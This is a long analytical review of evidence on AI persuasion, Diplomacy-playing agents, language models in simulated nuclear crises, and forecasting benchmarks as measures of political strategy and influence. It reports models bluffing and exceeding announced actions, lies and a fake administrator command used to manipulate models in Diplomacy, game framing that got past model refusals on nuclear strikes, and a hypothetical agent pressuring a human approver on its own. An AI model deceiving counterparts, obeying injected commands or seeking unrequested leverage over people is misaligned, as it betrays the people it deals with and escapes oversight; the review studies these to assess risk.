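Model size seems to matter least for single written messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* that the gains in persuasiveness fell off sharply as models grew. They suggest that larger models did better because they wrote more coherently. Once a model can write a clear message on the right topic, making it larger may add little persuasiveness.

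Results differ on whether conversation persuades people more than a single message. In the *Science* study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to its reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The *Science* study is much larger, so its estimate deserves more weight.

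The two studies agree better on tailoring, which added less than half a point in the *Science* study. Salvi and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against this than it seems. One of their comparisons was statistically significant and the other wasn't, but that doesn't show that the two differ.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger human opponents. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was an AI. In the first three, models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 debated ten UK policy issues, such as keeping the monarchy and allowing more immigration.

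| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, same prizes | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
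| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, same prizes | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(The row for coached debaters compares them with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows pool the experiments.)

The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues themselves. Persuaders earned a bonus for each conversation that depended on how well they did relative to the AI. Even so, the best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. The estimation method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. But when the researchers removed this adjustment, no more people outperformed the AI than would be expected by chance.

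The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion. It also showed what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but they became only 1 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance.

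The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people chose to give to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation achieves.

Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4 pence and Claude raised it by 17.2 pence, 2.7 times as much. A later revision of the paper reports increases of 6.6 and 21.3 pence, a ratio of more than three. Both ratios are very uncertain. In the first version, the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 0 to 12.8 pence, and the ratio becomes very large as that effect approaches zero. The difference of 10.8 pence between Claude and the canvassers in that version, with a margin of error of about 4 pence,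 is stronger evidence that Claude did better.

Some of the conditions suited the AI. The canvassers were typing to strangers, whereas much of their usual work depends on rapport. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. The stakes were also low, since giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than agreeing to a monthly donation.

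### Information, speed and accuracy

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately. To measure the effect of length and speed, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) shortened the AI's replies to about 51 words and slowed them to about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

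The restriction also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People rated the slower AI almost 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower on making them feel understood. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness. The *Science* study found the same pattern, and instructions to use facts worked better there than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values.

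The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the coached debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so the debaters must have had some other strength, perhaps a better choice of arguments. Slowing the AI changed the length and speed of its replies as well as the number of facts in them. Testing an AI that wrote long, instant replies with few facts would help separate these causes.

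For the question of separate domains, it may matter more that personal information was unimportant than that the AI won. An AI that presents 37 facts in favour of the monarchy can persuade many people without working out what any of them wants or believes. These trials are therefore strong evidence that AI can influence people in conversation, but weak evidence that it can tell what they are thinking. Donors also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers, which is the one hint of a broader skill.

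Models that used more facts also got more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had a language model check 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. The reply-choosing method also lowered accuracy in the Llama models, by about 2 points.

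The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making many claims eventually runs out of reliable ones. If so, developers might be able to build a model that is both persuasive and accurate. Training on successful conversations did raise accuracy by about 5 points without making the models less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

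### How long the effect lasts

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 team contacted its participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had also shrunk a great deal. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations when they offered people a new £1 bonus.

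The follow-up wasn't part of the original plan, and people who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't. But that difference alone probably doesn't explain a loss this large. One conversation can therefore be enough to influence a decision made immediately afterward, such as a donation or a purchase, but it is much less useful for holding a coalition together until the next election. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

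### Hostile audiences and particular people

People who disagree with a position aren't necessarily hard to persuade in a trial. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out less favourable and 3.7 points among those who started out more favourable, who had less room to move. Loyalty to a candidate seems harder to shift than opinions on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes.

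Distrust of the speaker can also weaken persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28%. This was a single warning from researchers. A politician's supporters might hear such warnings every day from people they trust, which could reduce the effect further.

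The volunteers in all these trials had agreed to listen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections replied to its chatbot. Even if every one of them had moved by the full 12.9 points, the average shift across all the targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points. Simon also sees attention as the main obstacle. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, somewhat less than the $100 for traditional campaigning.

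A charity needs donations from only some of the people it contacts, but a party leader who is two votes short of a majority needs particular members of parliament. If one of them, Ben, rates a bill at 30 out of 100, a shift of 13 points would take him to 43, and he would probably still vote against it. He also has advisers who can check the AI's claims, voters who may punish him, and rivals who may use an AI of their own. In the trials, participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, nobody argued the other side, and participants never had to deal with the persuader again.

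A more realistic test would recruit people who make real decisions, such as managers choosing a supplier for their company. An AI and a professional persuader would compete for each manager over several weeks, and the manager could check facts and consult colleagues. The trial would measure which contract the manager signed. Each decision would take far longer than a ten-minute chat, and there would be far fewer decisions to count.

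## Tests of political strategy: Diplomacy, simulated crises and forecasting

The persuasion trials tested one conversation at a time, but a party leader has to negotiate with several people who are also negotiating with one another. Researchers have tested this skill with the board game Diplomacy and with simulated international crises, and some use forecasts of world events as a rough substitute. Machines have beaten strong human players at Diplomacy, but apparently more by moving their pieces well than by winning allies. In simulated nuclear crises, recent language models bluffed and kept track of their opponents' reputations, but the rules rewarded escalation.

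### An attack that depends on a promise

In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers just before the First World War. A player who controls 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. All units are equally strong, so a unit can drive out another only with support from a second unit nearby, which may belong to another player.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical negotiation. Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak, the strait next to Sweden, and England has one in Norway. England promises to support a German move into Sweden. If a Russian fleet is defending Sweden, Germany needs that support to take the territory, because an attack with one unit against one changes nothing, while two against one succeeds.

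Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and nobody has to keep a promise. England may have made a better deal with Russia, or Germany may use its fleet to attack Norway instead. Before writing its orders, Germany has to judge what England wants, what Russia has offered, and whether England will need German help later.

Players also have to coordinate in the "no-press" version, which bans conversation. A support order counts only if it names the exact move the other unit makes, so two players who would both gain from an attack can fail because each expected the other to do something different.

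If nobody reaches 18 centres, researchers often score each player by squaring their number of centres and dividing the result by the sum of all seven players' squares. A player with 10 centres facing six players with 4 each scores 100/196, or 51%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

### Self-play and private conventions

DORA is the self-play agent that did well among its copies but poorly among human-like players. A player in Diplomacy can have more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders on a single turn, so no program can check them all. One of DORA's neural networks proposes promising orders for every player, and another estimates the value of the positions they lead to. DORA looks for an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders. It then tries small changes to the best ones and adds any that do better to the set. It trains both networks on the results of its games against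 itself.

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In 26 games against top human players, its average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck, so the enormous number of possible moves didn't prevent superhuman play. DORA's strategy still wasn't close to an equilibrium, because a program trained specifically to exploit it won 90.5% of games against it.

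The seven-player results are very different. The table shows how a single agent scored among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent built on human games. The "human-start" agent learned from human games before it began self-play.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
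| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

The two training runs of DORA differed only in their random starting point, yet each agent did badly among copies of the other. The runs had probably settled on different equilibria, as in the demand game, since lack of skill can't explain the result. The human-start agent did far better among SearchBots because it began from conventions that they shared.

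### A penalty for unusual play

Starting from human games isn't enough to keep an agent compatible with people, because self-play can gradually lead it away from human conventions. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained an agent called Diplodocus to maximise

$$\text{expected score}-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's probability of choosing each set of orders, and $\tau$ is the probability that a model trained to imitate people assigns to the same set. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two agree and grows as the agent favours orders that people rarely choose. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

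Suppose people in a certain position support their neighbour 80% of the time and attack it 20% of the time, and that attacking would raise the agent's expected score by 0.1. Under the formula, the agent attacks 22% of the time with $\lambda=1$, which is close to the human rate, 40% of the time with $\lambda=0.1$, and 97% of the time with $\lambda=0.02$. The agent departs far from human habits only when the gain from doing so is large relative to $\lambda$.

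Bakhtin and colleagues varied $\lambda$ during training because some people play more predictably than others. In real games, Diplodocus modeled the other players as staying fairly close to human habits but used a small $\lambda$ for its own moves. It therefore searched for strong replies to human-like play, whereas DORA had searched for strong replies to its own play.

They then ran a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one machine and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating.

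This shows that a machine can learn enough about human conventions from game records to do very well among strangers. But the penalty depends on what players typically do, not on what a particular opponent wants. In politics, that is closer to knowing how parliaments usually work than why a particular person is wavering.

### Cicero's tactics and its talk

Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, added conversation. It first plans its orders, and a language model then writes messages to fit the plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human participants' average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

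A player can win at Diplomacy through good tactics without being good at negotiation. To separate the effects of Cicero's messages and tactics, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and the other four were silent. Depending on the game, the three sent their normal messages, only the parts about moves, or random messages from old games.

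Messages limited to moves worked best, but they gained a player only 0.2 supply centres more than random messages did, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 supply centres, about 14 times as much.

This experiment may understate the value of talk, because copies of Cicero plan in the same way and can probably anticipate one another without talking, which people can't rely on. A better test would have Cicero play among people, with its messages switched on in half the games.

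Wongkamjan and colleagues did run two dozen games between Cicero and people, with a different aim. The human players recorded their intended orders before they talked, and the researchers read Cicero's intentions from its planning system. If Germany planned to enter the North Sea but went to Sweden after England asked it to, the researchers counted this as persuasion. If Germany agreed to go to Sweden but went elsewhere, they counted this as a broken commitment. The human players also marked which messages were lies.

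Cicero won nearly every game, including games against top players, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players. Its messages were mostly about immediate exchanges of help, while the best human players built lasting alliances. The counts of persuasion and deception are rough because a program had to translate free conversation into moves, and it scored only about 67 out of 100 for agreement with human annotators. Some broken commitments may also have been honest changes of plan.

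In a study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, people could reliably tell which player was Cicero. Kenneth Payne of King's College London writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?* that players in the online league apparently had no idea they were facing a machine. The two accounts are compatible, because the players in the study had been asked to look for one.

In Diplomacy, a player can make up for weak negotiation with better calculation, since every piece is visible and a clever combination of moves can win territory. A party leader two votes short of a majority, by contrast, can't gain them by arranging her existing votes more cleverly.

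### General language models at Diplomacy

Cicero can only play Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues tested general language models with no special training for the game. Each model played France, the easiest country, in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 scored highest. The models' scores correlated with their Chatbot Arena ratings at 0.65, so models that people prefer to talk to tended to play better. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the orders as invalid.

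When Duffy and colleagues banned conversation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on their scale, which was unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.021). With conversation, o3 led by only 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, skill at building good relations can lower a player's score. With only 20 games per model, however, the change in o3's lead may also be chance.

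Instructions had a large effect. Weaker models often ordered their units to stay in place, which usually wastes a turn. After Duffy and colleagues strongly urged Devstral-Small to attack, it won nine of ten games as France instead of three. As in the bargaining experiments, part of the weakness was a tendency that a new prompt could change.

In another experiment, every other country began as Turkey's enemy, and Turkey had one round of talks to improve its relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator command succeeded about as often as the best of these methods and improved relations by more than twice as much. This command exploited poor security, as the Inject+Voss agent's false system message did. One small model, Mistral-Small, played all the countries that Turkey had to persuade, so other models or people might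 respond differently.

### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The tournament had 21 games, with 329 turns in total. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike, and a government fighting for survival.

On each turn, both models went through the same steps.

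1. The model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to judge them.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intended action, then secretly chose a real one, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both sides' choices and moved the border in favour of whoever had escalated more.
5. Nuclear-level actions sometimes set off an "accident" that pushed them up to three steps higher. Only the side responsible knew that this was unintended.

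The 30 possible actions ranged in value from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the actions but not these values. The table shows each model's wins against the other two, its average error in predicting the opponent's action, and the share of its games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Prediction error without a deadline | Tactical nuclear use |
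|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 | 79% |

Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions. Once its actions reached the middle of the scale, it went further than announced 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as building trust when little was at stake and then exploiting it. But each side saw the other's announcement only after both had acted, so a false announcement couldn't mislead the opponent on that turn. It could only affect how the opponent interpreted later announcements.

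GPT-5.2 was restrained when it had unlimited time and aggressive when a deadline meant certain defeat. In one game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had described GPT-5.2's past behaviour accurately but did not account for how the deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to lose.

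At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices. (Some of the paper's footnotes contradict the main text by describing these two cases as GPT-5.2's own choices.) Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

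No model used any of the eight options involving concession or surrender. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. Whoever escalated more gained territory, a large enough lead won the game, and no player faced real deaths or an election. A model playing only to win would therefore seldom have had a reason to concede.

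The rules can't explain why the three models behaved so differently, since all of them played the same game. This is the best evidence in the study that models have strategic dispositions of their own. To the objection that the scenario's resemblance to the Cold War might have influenced how the models acted, Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its own style. But the prompt described one leader as unpredictable and dramatic, so Gemini's remarks about using its unpredictability as a tool may partly have come from playing that role.

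A test of restraint needs scenarios in which restraint can succeed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation, which should make it easier to distinguish a model that tends to escalate from one that is following the rules of a game.

Calling something a game can also change how a model behaves. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Payne's results may therefore be a poor guide to what these models would advise in a real crisis. The study also suggests that a user could get advice on a real crisis by describing it as a game.

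### The same crisis with human experts

Payne had no human players for comparison. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same simulated crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The human teams and the models played separately.

The players advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first of two moves, they recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. For each version of the instructions, the researchers ran 80 simulated games in which one model wrote the discussion for all six members of a team.

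The players could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10, and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often the model and the experts chose an action. This doesn't prove that they chose it equally often, so the counts don't show that the oldest model had the best judgment. The counts also give every action equal weight, although firing on a ship matters more than gathering intelligence.

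The study's detailed results are mixed, although Payne cites it as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people. In the first move, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, but all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. The second move showed no clear pattern. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives.

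The models were worst at representing differences between people. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' decisions. The simulated advisers also agreed with one another far too easily, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". In real cabinets, rivals want different things, and a political strategist has to know who those rivals are.

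These models are now very old, so the results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Comparing models with human experts is still the right method. If human experts played Payne's game under the same rules and also refused to concede anything, the cause would be the rules rather than the models.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are much easier to compare with human performance, because everyone can answer the same questions and the world supplies the answers. The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, the score is

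$$(p-o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose Ana says that a bill has an 80% chance of passing. She scores 0.04 if it passes and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

The score rewards honesty about uncertainty. If bills like this one pass 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.16. One who says 99% will do slightly better on the bills that pass but much worse on the rest, and will average about 0.20, which is worse.

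One correct forecast is weak evidence of forecasting skill. In his essay, Payne asked a language model whose training data ended in the summer of 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine. On nine of ten attempts, the model called an invasion likely, which meant a probability of 60% to 79%. A forecast of 70% would have scored 0.09. But the invasion had already happened when Payne asked, and a model that predicted invasions everywhere would have scored just as well.

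*ForecastBench* (2024) avoids this problem by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In its first results, the best models did worse than superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally good at predicting events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, for this comparison, the organisers gave each person a random 20 of the 200 questions and combined the answers. Combining forecasts usually improves them. If Ben says 60%, Chloe says 90% and the event happens, their scores average 0.085, but their average forecast of 75% scores 0.063, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors. Beating a group of superforecasters is therefore harder than beating a typical member.

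The forecasting site Metaculus runs a series of tournaments for AI systems. It combines the best systems from earlier rounds and compares them with about ten professional forecasters. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites Metaculus's post on the results for the first quarter of 2025, titled "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots".

Comparisons of this kind often use few questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that Metaculus compared models with people on 48 questions, while *Advancing Event Forecasting* reports about 100, possibly because they count different rounds. If a machine's score on a typical question differs from a person's by about 0.2 in either direction, chance alone would often produce an average gap of 0.03 over 48 questions, nearly as large as the penalty for saying 99% instead of 80%. Over 1,000 questions, the gap due to chance would be about 0.006. The winner of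 a tournament with many entrants has usually been lucky as well as good, so one first place for an AI system would be weaker evidence than good results over several tournaments.

### Forecasting as a substitute for political strategy

TakeOverBench uses ForecastBench scores to represent political strategy because forecasting is a basic part of strategic planning, and because nobody knows how well the available games, such as a cooperative version of Diplomacy, correspond to real political decisions. Forecasts at least concern real events, and a model can't improve its score by learning an opponent's weaknesses.

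TakeOverBench's scores are hard to interpret because its scale sets the best forecaster in the data to 100% and the worst to 0%. The highest score for a model is 23%, for GPT-5 of August 2025. If, for example, the best Brier score were 0.08 and the worst 0.18, a model with a Brier score of 0.157 would be at 23%. Adding a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.28 would raise the model to about 62%, even though its forecasts hadn't improved.

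GPT-5 also received the crowd's forecast with its questions, as did nearly all the models near the top. o3 scored 20% with the crowd's forecast and 8% without it, while GPT-4.5 scored 21% and 6%. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did better without it. For these models, the scale may therefore largely measure how well they use other people's judgment. All these figures are more than a year old, so they can't show whether the models of late 2026 have caught up with superforecasters.

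A bigger problem is that prediction is only a small part of strategy. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, an essay introducing a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, divides strategic reasoning into four levels. The table applies them to Ana, who leads a party without a majority.

| Level | Question | Ana's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if things continue? | Will the budget pass? |
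| 2 | What will happen if I take a familiar action? | Will Ben vote for it if I offer him a committee seat? |
| 3 | What would happen if I tried something new here? | Would a type of coalition that works abroad work in this parliament? |
| 4 | What new arrangement would make my goal possible? | Could a different budget process give the small parties a reason to join? |

ForecastBench questions are almost all on the first level, and some have nothing to do with politics. According to *AIA Forecaster*, they include questions about the Elo ratings of professional chess players, which makes the benchmark an odd measure of a skill that may be separate from chess.

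Payne's games are a small test of whether good predictors are also good strategists. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 predicted its opponents' actions almost as accurately as Claude and much more accurately than Gemini, but it lost all four of its games against them. It often foresaw trouble and did nothing about it. Four games are weak evidence, but they show how a model can predict its opponents well and still play badly.

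The opposite mistake, taking a low forecasting score to mean that a model has little political ability, is more dangerous because the persuasion trials found that AI can change opinions without any special insight into people. Forecasting is defensible as a temporary measure because it is cheap, objective and hard to cheat, but its results shouldn't reassure anyone about the skills it doesn't test.

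Questions on the second level would be a closer substitute. Suppose Ana wants to win over 40 undecided councillors. She picks 20 at random to meet in person and sends the other 20 a written briefing. Before she starts, a model predicts how each councillor would vote in either case. The votes would then test whether the model can predict which approach works on which councillors, and not just whether the motion will pass.

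### Years, reputations and institutions that react

Real political plans often take years. Ana might spend a whole parliament placing allies in local branches and doing favours that pay off only when the leadership falls vacant. The longest of Payne's games had 40 turns, and the Taiwan Strait exercise had two. A Diplomacy game can cover decades of imaginary time, but it ends before its players change jobs, lose interest or grow old. These tests therefore couldn't detect skill at long-range planning, whether or not it matters. Some writers argue that chaos makes such plans of little use to anyone.

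Reputation matters within these games but usually doesn't carry over from one to the next. The players in the Diplodocus tournament were anonymous, so nobody could punish a betrayal from an earlier game. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 appeared harmless for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear attack just before the deadline. It lost nothing by destroying its credibility because there was no next turn. A real government would still have to deal with neighbours who remembered the attack.

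Institutions are almost entirely missing from these simulations. In the Taiwan Strait exercise, the players' choices in the first move did not change the situation they faced in the second. Payne's simulated leaders have no parliament to consult and no generals who might refuse an order. Models may also misjudge how institutions behave under pressure. In March 2026, *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on a real conflict over Iran as it unfolded. The models rated nuclear threats as plausible and an actual detonation as very unlikely. But some, including Gemini 3.1 Flash, seemed to overestimate the chance that Iran would formally withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments, as though fighting would quickly end such commitments.

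In politics, courts can overturn a decision, and a defeated opponent can change the voting rules. If Ana wins a vote by bluffing, she may face an inquiry and a new alliance against her within a year. A test that ended with the vote would count the bluff as a success.

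## Where AI influence appears first: the arguments and the record

Experiments so far measure what AI can do in a game, a simulation or a paid conversation. Outside these settings, an AI system also needs an audience and often somebody's permission. These conditions explain the order in which AI has gained influence better than its skills do. Pricing software seems to have weakened competition between German petrol stations years before language models could argue well. Chatbots that beat debating champions still have trouble getting voters to reply.

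### Three routes to influence

People can use AI to sway others. If Ana's party runs a chatbot that talks to voters, Ana chooses the goal and the chatbot supplies the arguments.

AI can also gain influence when an institution delegates decisions to it. A petrol company might let a program set its prices, or a council might let one choose suppliers. Such a program can affect thousands of people without persuading any of them.

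An AI system might also seek influence that nobody asked it to seek. For example, a user might ask an agent to get a piece of software published, and the agent might decide on its own to pressure the person who has to approve it.

Evidence about one route to AI influence is weak evidence about the others. A chatbot that wins over voters for a candidate has shown skill at persuasion but no ambition of its own, and a pricing program may have neither.

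### Altman's prediction and the evolutionary argument

On 25 October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He gave no reasons in the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. Lee (2023) collected reactions in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. One analyst thought AI would become very good at learning which content persuades people, how often to show it and when, as digital advertising already does. This would require a lot of feedback but not much insight into any one person.

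A commenter on the forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects the opposite order, with AI becoming superhuman at mathematics long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. The commenter argues that people who could persuade others have long had a better chance of raising children, so the human mind is probably well adapted to persuasion. Nothing similar happened with mathematics, so AI has to beat a much higher human standard in persuasion.

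The results so far don't show a long delay. Hackenburg and colleagues held most of their conversations with debaters around the end of 2025, and AI was already winning. GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in FrontierMath's top tier in September 2026. A contest against people isn't equivalent to a set of problems, but according to the argument, mathematics should have come first by a wide margin.

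The argument also overlooks that if evolution made people good at persuading, it probably made them good at resisting persuasion too. That resistance hinders human and machine persuaders alike, so it may limit both without keeping AI less persuasive than people.

The evolutionary argument may still be right about persuasion in person. Our ancestors persuaded people they knew, helped by tone of voice, facial expression and a reputation built over years. The persuaders in the trials had none of these because they were typing to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that messages between friends can be unusually effective. A contest by video call between AI and people who already knew the listener would test the argument more fairly.

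Altman's prediction is harder to assess because "general intelligence" has no agreed measure. The trials support its claim about persuasion, but only for short text conversations.

### Long plans in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman predicted that AI would have its largest advantage in short tasks with results that people can check, such as engineering. They expected a much smaller advantage in leading companies or countries.

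1. People can judge a program or a bridge design on its own merits. They can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence only after the company has tried it.
2. The further ahead anyone looks, the more the outcome depends on chance and on how many other people react. Beyond some point, the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb, as with the weather.
3. Extra intelligence is therefore worth less as the plan gets longer.
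4. Long tasks are also harder to train on. If each step has a 10% chance of ruining the plan, 35% of ten-step attempts survive, but only 0.5% of fifty-step attempts do, so a system in training would rarely see a success.
5. People will have AI engineers and advisers to help them. An AI system with long-range plans would have to beat people with that help, not people on their own.

Unpredictability may not keep an advantage small, because a leader can change the plan as events unfold. Suppose two companies each make 1,000 decisions, gaining a coin for each right one and losing a coin for each wrong one. One company is right 55% of the time and the other 50%. Nobody can predict exactly where either will be after 1,000 decisions, but the first will finish ahead almost 99% of the time. A small advantage in short-range judgment can grow into a large one over the years without long-range foresight.

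Barak and Edelman could reply that the company with a human leader can use AI for each of those decisions too. The disagreement would then be about whether the human leader adds anything. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and engines used to beat engines alone at chess. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner would no longer help. Human leaders might also stop being useful, although a company's owners, unlike chess players, have to decide what counts as winning.

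Occupations don't divide neatly into short-range and long-range work either. Many chief executives are thinking about the next quarter. A reader of the essay points out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton, by contrast, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would work. Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof.

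The authors were also sceptical about social manipulation, comparing it to using superior intelligence to talk a dog out of a bone. The 2026 persuasion trials are evidence against that comparison, since AI shifted adults' opinions more than debating champions did. But a ten-minute conversation is a short task with a measurable result, so AI's success at it fits the rest of their argument quite well.

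### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman support their third step with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, grouped by the men's later occupations. The data come from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The table gives each group's average score, in standard deviations above the mean for all the men tested, and its average annual earnings.

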